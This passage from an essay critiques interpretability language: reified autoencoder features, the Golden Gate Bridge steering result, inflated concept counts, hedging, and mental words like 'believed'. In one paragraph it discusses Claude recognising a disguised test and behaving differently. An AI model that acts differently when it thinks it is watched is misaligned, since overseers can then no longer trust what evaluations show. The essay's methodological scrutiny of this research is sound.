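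Much of what interpretability researchers have found supports the criticism of labels. But a few bad labels and one good one, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, can't show how common either kind is. The comparison with IQ also leaves out that researchers can change a feature's activity and observe the effect, whereas Spearman couldn't raise a person's general intelligence and see whether every test score rose. When researchers held the bridge feature's activity at a fixed level, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. That doesn't prove that the feature is a unit the model uses, but it is a kind of evidence that factor analysis lacked.

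The charge is stronger against statements about how many concepts a model has. Weatherby and colleagues mention the 10 million that Anthropic was said to have found in Claude. Researchers choose the size of an autoencoder's dictionary before training it, and Lin and Liu point to an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one. "Claude has 10 million concepts" presents a fact about the tool as a fact about Claude, so "Our dictionary has 10 million entries" is more accurate.

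The best defence of words like "awareness" is that researchers define them and use them as shorthand, without which science would be very slow. In *Mermin habitually answers opinions real and abstract*, published in Physics Today, David Mermin calls the ether a spectacular example of an unwarranted reification, but adds that creative thinking would be difficult without any reifications. He advises being ready to question even successful ones when they start to cause serious trouble.

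Readers can check whether a word is shorthand by replacing it with its definition. "NLA-measured awareness fell when the prompts became more realistic" becomes "fewer transcripts had a description that mentioned a test when the prompts became more realistic", which is clumsier but means the same thing. "Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated" becomes "a description mentioned a test, but Claude's output did not". This version doesn't mention a belief, so "believed" added a claim to the original sentence.

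An additional claim can still be worth making because it can add a testable prediction. For example, "Claude believes that this is a test" predicts that Claude will behave differently once it recognizes a disguised test, while "the prompt looks like a benchmark" does not. Researchers should call the claim about belief a hypothesis until they have tested that prediction.

### When hedging misleads

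Hedging every claim can also mislead readers. Consider "this neuron may detect legal language". For the invented neuron, "may" makes the association with legal texts sound uncertain, although it is certain in this sample, and leaves open the claim about detection, which the data contradict. "It fires on 60% of legal texts, but 70% of its firings are on other texts" is almost as short and makes both findings clear.

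If a paper puts "may" in front of every claim, readers also can't tell the well-tested claims from the guesses. A claim that something "may" be true is very hard to refute, because almost any result is compatible with it. Researchers can then take credit if the idea is right and point to the hedge if it is wrong.

Weatherby and colleagues argue that the notice in Anthropic's apps that Claude can make mistakes encourages people to see Claude as something that can also tell the truth. As an objection to the notice this seems overstated, since users do need to know that answers can be wrong, but the point applies well to mental vocabulary. A researcher who writes "Claude may believe that it is being tested" hedges only whether Claude has this particular belief, and still assumes that Claude has beliefs. Adding "possibly" or "in some cases" would not remove that assumption. Researchers can avoid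 it by writing "Some descriptions of Claude's activations mention a test", which needs no hedge because it reports only what they observed.
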